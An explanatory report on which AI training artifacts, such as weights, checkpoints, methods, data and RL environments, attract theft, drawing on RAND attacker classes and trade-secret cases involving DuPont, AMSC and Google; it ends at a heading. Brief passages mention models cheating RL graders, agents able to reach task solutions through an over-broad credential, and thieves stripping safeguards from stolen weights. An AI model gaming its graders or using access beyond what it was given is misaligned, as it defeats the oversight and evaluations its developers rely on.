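# Which AI training artifacts attract theft as models grow more capable

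## What an AI developer has to steal and who would want it

An AI training artifact is anything that a developer produces or uses in making a model and that someone else could take, whether a file on a server or knowledge in an engineer's head. The best-known artifact is the finished model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Producing the weights takes months of experiments, data gathering and training. This work also produces unpublished methods, datasets, practice tasks with their scoring code, and copies of the half-trained model. Developers often go on to make smaller models that imitate the large one. Criminals, rival companies, departing employees and governments each have a use for some of these artifacts and hardly any use for others.

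Closed developers rarely disclose the artifacts they hold, so the clearest view comes from a team that released nearly everything. In November 2026, the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six language models along with the data, code and intermediate copies behind them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents the release. Nobody needs to steal these files because anyone can download them, but their forms and sizes give a fair idea of what a commercial laboratory keeps private, probably on a larger scale.

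### From research idea to released model

The work starts with small experiments because the full training run costs too much to repeat. Before training its largest model, the K2 Team had to decide how much text the model should process between updates to its weights. It trained small models of three sizes, testing two amounts of text for each size and nine learning rates for each amount (54 runs, by that count), and then halved the amount it had planned to use. The experiments produced a number, 34 million tokens per update (a token is a word or a piece of one), and some judgment about how far to trust it, since one of the three sizes did slightly worse on held-out text with the smaller amount.

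Unpublished knowledge of this sort is an algorithmic secret, a method or piece of know-how that makes models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research institute RAND, calls these secrets algorithmic insights. They range from a tuning trick that fits in a few sentences to a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. The short ones are harder to guard because one person can memorize them. Algorithmic secrets are kept in code, design documents, chat messages and people's heads, and many people handle them. In an earlier study of protecting weights, RAND (2024) pointed out that researchers and efficiency engineers all need to know a model's architecture, the layout of its parts, but few of them need to read the weights.

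Thieves could also take the training data. K2-Horizon's published training data fills 21.6 terabytes, and its pretraining text includes about 10 trillion tokens that other models wrote. A dataset's size is a poor guide to its value, because developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND noted, and a thief gains little from a copy of the public web. A developer's selection of data is harder to reproduce. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's engineers took a smaller model late in its training and trained it on another 100 billion tokens, with new legal datasets in the mix. Its average score on a legal test rose from 64.6 to 74.7. A rival who learned of that result would know what to collect, even without the files. Both the company's data engineers and outside suppliers handle this material.

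Pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict the next token, uses most of the computing power. Its typical artifact is the checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the released version. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps so that engineers could go back when a run went wrong. The largest model's 450,000 pretraining steps therefore produced about 1,800 checkpoints. The team deleted most of them over time, usually keeping one per 5,000 steps, and a scheduled job copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. The team published 380 checkpoints across its six models. A closed developer with similar habits would have many near-finished copies of its model to guard, in more than one place.

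A full checkpoint also holds the optimizer state, which the released file lacks. This is the running record that the training algorithm keeps for every weight and needs to continue smoothly. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) resumed training from a downloaded checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the research institute AI2, saved at step 1,907,359. It loaded the weights and optimizer state together and used AI2's published settings. Someone who stole a closed developer's checkpoint and training settings could do the same. Checkpoints from before safety training are also attractive because the model has not yet learned to refuse anything.

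The model next goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The set of tasks is the RL environment, and the grader is code, a rubric or a model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi assembled environments for a model with 1.02 trillion weights. The company drew coding tasks from public software projects, its employees' everyday programming requests and licensed data vendors, and had AI agents write more. A coding task contains a problem statement, tests and often a reference solution.

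Most of the value of these training tasks comes from checking them. Xiaomi had an agent attempt each coding task four times, and a second agent looked for attempts that the tests had graded incorrectly. For tasks with a reference solution, the tests had to produce the same results across eight reruns. A "hack agent" searched for ways to cheat, and the engineers kept repairing the environments until it found none. The number of tasks can be modest. The K2 Team trained on 5,600 office tasks, 7,500 reasoning problems (some from outside vendors) and 15,000 instruction-following prompts. Xiaomi put the cost of RL for its largest model at $2.6 million, about an eighth of it for grading. During that run, the model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

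A grader may be a short script or a large model. NVIDIA's release includes a separate 550-billion-weight model that was used to judge answers. The people who handle environments include vendors, contractors and RL engineers, and the model in training also interacts with them. The K2 Team placed a GitHub credential in the isolated machines where its agents worked so that they could make more requests to the site. The credential also accidentally gave access to the team's private repositories, where agents could find solutions to their tasks.

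Training ends with the final weights. The largest K2-Horizon model occupies 758 gigabytes, or two bytes for each of its 379 billion weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights according to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), would take about 3.2 terabytes at the same precision. Quantized copies, which store each weight in fewer bits, are smaller. Files of this size take time to move, which RAND counted as a help to defenders. But a company has to put the weights wherever it processes customers' requests. Training tends to run on uniform clusters built for the purpose, according to *CloakLM* (2026), whereas serving a model can involve rented chips and shared data centers in many locations.

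Many developers also make smaller versions by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Xiaomi published a distilled model with 9 billion weights, less than a hundredth the size of its flagship. A K2-Horizon model of about that size takes up 18 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. A rival can also make a distilled model without stealing any files, by training on the answers that the original gives to paying customers.

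### Using a model and being able to build one

A thief can use stolen model weights immediately, given chips to run the model on and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND estimated the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A stolen method doesn't give the thief a working model, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that it can be worth more than any single model because the thief can use it to build successive generations of frontier AI and adapt it to its own equipment.

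Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A thief who stole the technique before publication would have gained no model to deploy, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. Datasets and reinforcement learning environments belong with techniques rather than with finished models, since both are inputs to the next model.

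The argument is explicitly conditional, because a training recipe is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. Anyone else has to sell it or use it to close a narrow gap. Using stolen weights takes much less, though more than it did in 2024. Xiaomi's training attempts averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each, and a thief who wants to run thousands of agents at that length needs many chips.

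Using a model and building one overlap, because a strong model is also a tool for making other models. The K2 Team relied mainly on two other developers' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, to write tasks and worked examples for the last stage of its own training. Solar Open 2's developers initialized about 2.3 percent of its weights from those of its predecessor. A model's weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make it. Still, the RAND argument seems right that the weights do not supply the knowledge needed to make the next, better version. That argument rests on reasoning and consultation with 20 specialists, and RAND did not try to measure what any particular theft was worth.

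Every artifact also has a shelf life, which is how long it stays valuable before it is outdated, published or discovered independently. Some methods give an advantage for weeks and others for years. Weights also lose value as matching them becomes easier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, training a model from scratch to match a stolen one would take about an eighth as much computing power after two years.

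### Who the thieves are

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time and money they can put into one operation. It pairs each class with a security level meant to stop it. The 2024 study introduced the classes, and the 2026 study kept them.

| Class | RAND's label | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
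| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has access and far less money |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State infrastructure and legal cover |
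| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State access built up over decades |

These figures define the classes and are not records of what thefts have cost. RAND warned that an additional operation may cost a state much less than these totals, because its intelligence service reuses tools it has already paid for. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few targets they care about most.

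A criminal group wants something it can turn into money quickly. Weights suit it because, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns, a thief who has them can strip out the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. Any file that the owner would pay to keep private suits it too. A training method is less suitable because the group can profit from it only by finding a buyer. Such a group also has no reputation to lose, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that weight thieves in general escape the legal and commercial pressures that push developers toward caution.

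A rival company has the chips and staff that a criminal lacks. *CloakLM* argues that such a company could serve a stolen model to customers at almost no extra cost and wipe out the original developer's advantage. This is technically feasible, but a company that sells openly may have to explain in court where its model came from. Stealing methods, data choices or training environments carries less of this risk. Some training techniques leave no sign in the finished product that an outsider could detect, which makes them a more natural target for a competitor.

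Departing employees don't fit neatly into the budget classes. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because of their access, and its experts judged the risk from former employees feasible even at the amateur level. These employees usually want a job at a competitor, a company of their own, or continued access to their old work. They need only their memory and a personal laptop to take a short method or a slide deck. They seldom have a use for the material on their own, so its value depends on who hires them next.

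A state may want everything an AI developer has. Weights would give its agencies a leading model to use without supervision. According to *AI Security Priorities*, their theft could erase years of technological advantage, though the claim comes from a passage arguing for hardware to protect weights. Methods help a government whose companies are short of chips, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that foreign intelligence services are mostly after methods. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, reported in Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*, he named China and asked the US government to step in. Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies* quotes him on "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code." Amodei supposed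 that some thefts had succeeded but gave no example, so the remark is evidence only of what one developer fears losing.

### What a theft is worth to the thief

Since the same file can be precious to one thief and useless to another, it helps to write the comparison down:

**expected gain = P × U × V × T − C**

P is the chance that the theft succeeds. U is the share of the artifact's value that the thief can use with its own chips, data and staff. V is what the artifact is worth per month, at the current level of capability, to someone able to use it fully. T is the number of months until the thief would have had the artifact anyway, through its own research, a publication or an open release. C is the cost of the attempt, including the likely punishment. The formula is a way to compare the cases that follow on the same terms, and does not appear in any published study.

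Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a rival developer is considering stealing a training method worth $10 million a month. It estimates a 20 percent chance of success (P = 0.2), could use half of the method's value (U = 0.5), and would find the method on its own in six months. The attempt costs $2 million, including lawyers. The expected gain before that cost is 0.2 × 0.5 × $10 million × 6 = $6 million, which leaves $4 million after it. A criminal group with the same opportunity but no training cluster, and a U of 0.02, would lose about $1.8 million on average unless it found a buyer.

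The formula holds V constant over T, so it undervalues a method whose benefits build up over several generations of models. It also counts gains in dollars, which a state will not do. And it measures only what the thief gains, but a group that posts stolen weights online may earn nothing and still do enormous damage.

More capable models need not make theft more rewarding. Suppose capability doubles V to $20 million a month, while faster research across the industry cuts T from six months to three. The rival's expected gain is still $4 million. If T stayed at six months, the gain would rise to $10 million.

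## Recipes and source code taken from DuPont and American Superconductor

We can check these calculations against thefts in older industries, where courts have had years to establish who took what and what it was worth. Two closed American prosecutions illustrate the difference between learning to build something and getting a working copy of it. Walter Liew, an engineer in California, sold DuPont's method of making a white pigment to a Chinese state-owned group. Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker, obtained the source code for its turbines' electrical controls through an employee of its American supplier.

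### DuPont's pigment process

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics and paper. Since the 1940s DuPont had made it by a chloride process, which cost less, produced less waste and gave a better pigment than the sulfate process that Chinese plants used. The Chinese government tried to buy the technology in the early 1990s. According to Judge Owens's opinion in *United States v. Liew* (2017), DuPont asked for $75 million for a license, and the government settled for a different process from the former Soviet Union. In an indictment that Judge Collins quoted in *USA v. Pangang Group Company, Ltd* (2025), prosecutors later alleged that DuPont would not sell or license the technology to Chinese companies.

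Liew, an electrical engineer, learned from Chinese officials that the process was a priority. In 1997 he met two retired DuPont engineers, Robert Maegerle and Tim Spitler, and hired both as consultants. Each had certified on leaving DuPont that he had returned its confidential material. In 2004 Liew wrote to the chairman of the Pangang Group, a state-owned metals company, that his firm had "mastery of the complete DuPont way." Pangang signed a $6.18 million contract with him in November 2005 to upgrade an existing plant. A second contract, signed in May 2009 for $17.8 million, covered a new plant in Chongqing. The two contracts together came to about a third of the license fee that DuPont had quoted in the 1990s.

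Prosecutors charged Liew over five trade secrets. One was the process as a whole, and the other four were documents about it: a plant drawing, a flow sheet, a report on a computer model of the main reaction, and a 407-page compilation called the Basic Data Document. DuPont wrote the compilation so its engineers could design new plants without repeating decades of mistakes.

Samples of the pigment would have been no substitute for DuPont's process details. Prosecutors alleged that China was a net importer of titanium dioxide, so it could already buy as much as it was willing to pay for, but it lacked a cheap way to make it. Part of DuPont's advantage was that its plants could run on low-grade ore, which the finished pigment would hardly reveal. The general chemistry was no secret, but Owens located the value in "the minute details and data" of DuPont's technology, and prosecutors argued that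 nobody could design a plant from textbooks and patents. Samples would also run out, and Liew's customers wanted a 100,000-ton factory. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals and Company Found Guilty of Conspiracy to Sell Trade Secrets*, the aim was to build such plants without paying for the research.

The former employees supplied documents and advice. Liew paid Maegerle $370,000 between 2004 and 2011, and Maegerle gave him details of DuPont's plant at Kuan Yin in Taiwan. Spitler provided documents, including a reference sheet that Liew used to check his numbers. Spitler's lawyer later declared that DuPont itself had shipped Spitler the boxes of papers when he retired, and that Spitler thought they were worthless when he sold them. Owens noted errors in that declaration.

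Two consulting firms that Pangang hired to review the Chongqing project concluded in 2009 that the technology came from DuPont. That same year, DuPont heard that Liew might be using its information. It received an anonymous letter about one of his employees in August 2010 and sued in April 2011. In March 2014, a jury convicted Liew of economic espionage, trade secret offenses and other crimes. The judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Orrick's *Federal District Court in San Francisco Sentences More Defendants* (2014) reports that the judge also ordered him to forfeit $27.8 million and pay $511,667 in restitution. Maegerle received 30 months in prison.

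On appeal in 2017, Owens and two colleagues upheld the espionage and trade secret convictions. They reversed two others for witness tampering and conspiring to obstruct justice, and sent the case back for resentencing. The trial judge reduced the term to 12 years in October 2018. In June 2020, according to FindLaw's *Order Granting Motion to Reduce Sentence*, the judge released Liew to home confinement about five months early, after Liew had been on a ventilator with COVID-19.

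No one established how much money the theft cost DuPont. The company said it had spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" developing its secrets, while the defense put the loss at or near zero. DuPont could not show lost profits because no one had used the stolen technology as of July 2014, more than eight years after the first contract. The judge instead used Liew's gain, which was $22.5 million or $28 million depending on how expenses were treated.

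Pangang's trial began on July 7, 2026, and ended without a verdict within a week, when the Justice Department dropped the charges with prejudice, which bars it from bringing them again. The department gave no reason, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Pangang's role therefore remains an allegation, although a court did make a finding on Liew's.

### American Superconductor's control code

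American Superconductor, now called AMSC, sold software and equipment that regulate the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. One of its products keeps a turbine running through brief dips in grid voltage. Sinovel bought these systems for the turbines it built and accounted for nearly 80 percent of AMSC's revenue until May 2011, according to PI Magazine Asia's *Sinovel Indicted for Stealing Trade Secrets*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin* summarizes an indictment alleging that by March 2011 Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million for past deliveries and had contracted to buy more than $700 million of further goods and services.

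Dejan Karabasevic ran the automation engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. On February 26, 2011, a Sinovel manager emailed him a contract worth about $1.7 million over roughly six years, which would have doubled his pay, according to the indictment quoted in Green Building Advisor's *A Chinese Firm Is Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets*. The offer was about 0.2 percent of what Sinovel owed or had agreed to spend. On March 7, Karabasevic copied the source code from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Austria.

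Sinovel could use the code almost immediately because it already had everything else it needed. It built the turbines, which contained AMSC's equipment, and had been running AMSC's software as a paying customer. The source code, the readable version that engineers compile into the running program, let Sinovel change that software and install it without AMSC's permission. By June 2, less than three months after the copying, the Sinovel manager was reporting a voltage test at a wind farm in Gansu.

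Sinovel still needed some help from the person who knew the code. Eco-Business' *China's Sinovel charged with stealing trade secrets* reports, based on emails the FBI obtained, that Karabasevic modified the code to run more smoothly when a second Sinovel manager complained of error messages.

AMSC discovered the theft by accident while testing new control software on a Sinovel turbine. It had designed the software to disable the turbine when the test period ended, but the blades kept turning. Technicians copied the turbine's software and sent it to AMSC's research center in Austria, where it appeared to be a stolen version of the company's own code, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek story reposted in Infowarrior's *China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies*. Later, the American builders of several Massachusetts turbines that ran the stolen software also helped investigators.

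AMSC's revenue fell from more than $100 million in the first quarter of 2011 to $9 million in the next because Sinovel stopped honoring its contracts, according to WGBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018). AMSC cut almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. Sinovel argued in court that it had ended the relationship because AMSC had not met its own obligations. It also said there was no evidence that Karabasevic had taken the code without authorization, and that AMSC had protected the code poorly.

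A federal jury in Wisconsin rejected that account in January 2018 and convicted Sinovel of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud. In July the judge found that AMSC's losses exceeded $550 million. The court fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the maximum available according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*, although prosecutors had said in 2013 that the fine could reach twice the loss. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million in a settlement, and $850,000 to other victims. These payments total about $60 million, less than prosecutors said Sinovel already owed for goods it had received.

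### What to look for in AI cases

Pangang and Sinovel each wanted the one piece they were missing, and neither had a use for what the other sought. If AI thieves behave the same way, we would expect rival companies to steal methods and criminal groups to steal weights. Two cases can't establish this, because both buyers also had access to an insider and may have taken what was available. Better evidence would be an AI thief who had access to several artifacts and left the most expensive one behind.

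Know-how was also harder to transfer than files. In his notes of conversations with Spitler, Liew wrote that a plant would fail without experienced startup and maintenance people, "[e]ven with the best technology with stolen prints." He hired seven to ten employees for the first Pangang project, none of whom had worked with titanium dioxide, and his in-house expert, Maegerle, admitted to being "an oxidizer man, not a chlorinator man." This may partly explain why the technology was still idle in 2014, though the lawsuit and the criminal investigation could also explain it. Sinovel needed one engineer to fix errors. This evidence suggests that a stolen AI training method would be worth much more to a rival that also hires someone who has used it. If a thief got good results from a training recipe without such a person, that would be evidence against this idea.

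Sinovel, the company that profited, was testing the code in June 2011 but was not convicted until six and a half years later. Austrian authorities could arrest Karabasevic, and a court in Klagenfurt convicted him in September 2011. It sentenced him to 12 months in jail and two years of probation, and ordered him to pay 200,000 euros in damages, according to North American Windpower's *Ex-AMSC Engineer Sentenced To Jail For Industrial Espionage*. The cost term in the formula can therefore be large and come quickly for an employee, but may be small and distant for a foreign company.

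Economic espionage is also hard to prove because it requires intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August 2026, a judge threw out the espionage counts against former Google engineer Linwei Ding for lack of such proof but let the theft counts stand, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026).

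### Where the comparison fails

DuPont opened its first chloride plant in 1948. More than 70 years later, prosecutors still considered the company's process documents too sensitive to show Pangang, the defendant, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Firm Faces U.S. Trial Over Stolen Secrets It Can't See* (2019). Because the secret kept its value for so long, a buyer could be delayed by most of a decade and still have something worth building.

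An AI method may stay valuable for only a few months, so a slow thief would find it worthless by the time the consultants were hired and the equipment was running. The short life also makes the courts nearly irrelevant to a fast thief. If a method stays valuable for six months and the case takes as long as Sinovel's, the verdict comes more than six years after the advantage has gone.

A copied weights file is exact and ready to run, whereas someone with stolen plant drawings still has to build the plant and can make mistakes at every stage. AMSC's source code was closer to ready to use, but only for someone with compatible turbines, which few companies had. Many more organizations own or can rent chips that run AI models. Weights should therefore have the most possible users and require the least help from an experienced insider.

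The size of AMSC's loss is also a poor guide to what an AI developer would lose from theft. AMSC lost so much because the thief was also its main customer and stopped buying. An AI developer with many customers would probably lose business more gradually, and a state that used a stolen model in private might not reduce the developer's sales.

The last difference is that AI theft is harder to detect, which affects which cases are available to study. AMSC's technicians could plug into a turbine and read the software on it. No AI developer can do that with a rival's training cluster, and the rival's finished model may show no sign of theft. The AI thefts that reach court are therefore likely to be those in which someone copied files from a monitored system or a colleague came forward. Cases in which an engineer memorized the methods will be rare among them, even if such thefts are common.

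## Chip and data center designs taken from Google by Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole documents about the machines on which the company trains its models. He copied the files from a monitored network, and Google eventually found the transfers in its logs. The designs count as algorithmic secrets in the broad sense because a more efficient machine makes every model cheaper to train, although a thief could not have learned from them how to train a model.

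### Ding's job at Google and his two other companies

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software for its supercomputing data centers, which it uses to train and run its own models and to rent computing power to other companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most AI companies use, run efficiently. The job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them.

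Prosecutors alleged that Ding copied documents to a personal cloud account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023. The theft charges cover a slightly shorter period that ends on April 17, 2023. By the government's count, he took 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

About three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company whose plans included software to speed up machine learning on GPUs. The emails indicated that he had been offered the job of chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Shanghai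 Zhisuan Technology. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

Zhisuan proposed to develop a cluster management system, the software that assigns work to the chips in a data center. MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup incubator, accepted the company and invested for a 7 percent stake. Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing on November 24, 2023. Five days later he sent colleagues a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it."

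### What the documents described

Training a large model takes thousands of chips working on one calculation. Each chip does part of the work and must keep exchanging results with the others, so a slow connection or a poor schedule leaves expensive chips idle. Ding's documents covered most layers of such a system.

Google designs its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The chip has separate parts for doing most of the arithmetic, speeding up calculations in which most of the numbers are zero, accessing fast memory and connecting to other TPUs. Google puts several TPUs in a machine, installs the machines in racks and links the racks. It buys its GPUs from another company but designs the machines and connections around them. It also designed a network card, the SmartNIC, which moves data so that a server's main processor doesn't have to.

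Prosecutors sorted the stolen secrets into seven categories, counting the TPU's internal details separately from the design of TPU systems.

| Part of the machine | Hardware documents | Software documents |
|---|---|---|
| TPUs | Instruction sets and internal specifications of the chip; design and performance of TPU machines and systems | Managing each TPU, passing data between TPUs, assigning groups of them to jobs |
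| GPUs | Design and performance of Google's custom GPU machines and systems | Passing data between GPUs, assigning groups of them to jobs |
| SmartNIC | Specifications for a chip component that moves data quickly across large networks | High-performance and cloud networking |

A company that knows how to connect ten thousand chips can sell computing power to anyone who trains a model, regardless of which model is best that year. A model's weights don't show how to connect the chips, so a finished model would have done little for Zhisuan's plan. Prosecutors cited a December 2023 internal memo in which Zhisuan planned to offer its services to Chinese government agencies and universities.

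Designs like these probably also stay useful longer than a model does. Prosecutors said Google had spent more than ten years on the technology, so a newcomer might need years to catch up (a large T in the formula). A model stolen in 2023 would have been outdated long before the trial. A particular chip's details also become outdated when its successor arrives, but methods for connecting and scheduling thousands of chips should last longer.

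Zhisuan could have used (U) some of these documents more easily than others. The GPU and scheduling documents were close to Ding's own job and would help anyone able to buy GPUs. The TPU designs are useful mainly to an organization that can develop a chip and have it manufactured, which would be hard for a startup. Some of these designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, which design their own chips, and to reduce its reliance on Nvidia, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. A large Chinese chip designer, cut off from the best American GPUs, could therefore have gained much more from the same files than Zhisuan.

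The documents may also have helped Ding raise money while the supercomputer was still a proposal. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), a prosecutor told the jury that Ding uploaded more of Google's documents when potential investors asked for technical details.

The evidence doesn't show that Ding could have taken a model and chose something else. According to the indictment, he had access to confidential information about models, but that is different from permission to copy their weights, so he may never have had the choice. The material he took matched both his job and his business plan, and either could explain why he took it. The trial also dealt with only 105 of the 1,255 documents, so the charges are an incomplete guide to what he wanted.

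### How Google missed the copying for 19 months

Google had many of the usual safeguards. Its data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers out of the network, and the company logged employees' uploads to cloud storage. It automatically limited network access for staff traveling to China. It also alerted its security team if an employee's badge and network connection appeared in different places.

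None of this stopped nearly a year of uploads, and prosecutors said that the way Ding copied the documents helped him avoid immediate detection. Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China to a second personal account. On December 8 he told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted everything he had taken. That day, for the third time that week, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office entrance to make it look as though he was at work in the United States.

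Google apparently did not look through his older transfers at that point. It did so around December 29, after learning about his pitch in Beijing, and found the uploads that had begun 19 months earlier. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on December 26, so the download came after he had signed the statement but before Google found the uploads. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

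A limit on large transfers would probably not have caught Ding, because the files were small and he took them a few at a time. At roughly 3,000 characters a page, 14,000 pages of plain text come to about 42 megabytes, and the largest K2-Horizon model is about 18,000 times bigger. Diagrams would add to the total.

### The trial and the defense's case

On March 6, 2024, the Justice Department announced Ding's arrest on four counts of trade secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). The superseding indictment of February 2025 replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of trade secret. Prosecutors cited Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai as evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government. In the application, he promised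 to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards.

At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable steps to protect them. They said that more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents, that some of the documents carried no confidentiality notice, and that some of the information was already public in patents. The claim about access is hard to reconcile with the indictment, in which prosecutors alleged that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose work involved them.

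The defense also argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, and that prosecutors were asking the jury to guess at his plans. His lawyer, Lora Krsulich, told jurors in her opening statement that being a bad employee is not a crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on January 29 after deliberating for three hours, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports. To convict him of theft, jurors had to reject the argument that Google had protected the documents too poorly for them to be secrets. But the law requires only reasonable protection, which is a modest standard, and the 160,000 figure, if correct, suggests that Google shared many of these designs very widely.

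### The acquittal on espionage and the sentence

Judge Vince Chhabria doubted the espionage counts because the charged uploads ended in April 2023, but the evidence of Ding's interest in working with Chinese government bodies came from September 2023 or later. Prosecutors replied that the December download was part of the same crime. Chhabria said at a May 2026 hearing that he did not see how moving already stolen files "to a different medium" could be theft, as reported in Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

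The judge upheld the theft convictions on June 29. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him on the "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and the startup Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. On August 20 the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, so as the rulings stand, the courts have not found that he stole the files for a state. The judge wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government," as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

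On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine differ. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (MLex, 2026).

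Liew's reduced sentence for selling DuPont's process was 12 years, so punishments for insiders can vary widely. They can also be slow to arrive, as Ding was sentenced more than three years after the last upload in the charges. For an employee deciding whether to steal, the formula's cost term may therefore be smaller than the Karabasevic case suggests, although Ding also lost his job and, most likely, his company's prospects.

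In October 2026 the Justice Department was appealing Ding's acquittal on espionage charges, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus, saying that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets. That claim is the government's attribution, and the jury decided only whether Ding was guilty. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said that the country's AI achievements owed nothing to stolen secrets.

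### How much Zhisuan could have built

The jury's verdict is good evidence that people will steal infrastructure designs, but it shows little about what they can do with them, because the jury did not have to decide whether Zhisuan could build a working supercomputer. The prosecution's expert witnesses came closest to estimating this. According to a prosecutor's summary, they testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process." That seems plausible for a team with the chips, money and engineers to do the rest, but Zhisuan was a startup with seed capital.

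Unlike Liew's customers, Ding had recent experience of running the technology. But he had worked on GPU software, and three of the seven categories concerned a chip that was not the focus of his job. His conduct doesn't suggest a well-organized project either. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." That remark describes the thief, and is little evidence of what the documents would be worth to a chip company with a few hundred experienced engineers. Their value could be tested by asking engineers outside Google how many months the 105 documents would save them, or by finding a machine whose design copied Google's.

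## Algorithmic secrets at issue in xAI's lawsuits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of taking the source code behind its Grok models. That code is closer to the training itself than Linwei Ding's documents, which described the machines that train models. Li was about to join OpenAI, a direct competitor with the chips and staff to use a stolen method. xAI sued Li in August 2025 and OpenAI a month later.

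### The code that xAI says Li copied

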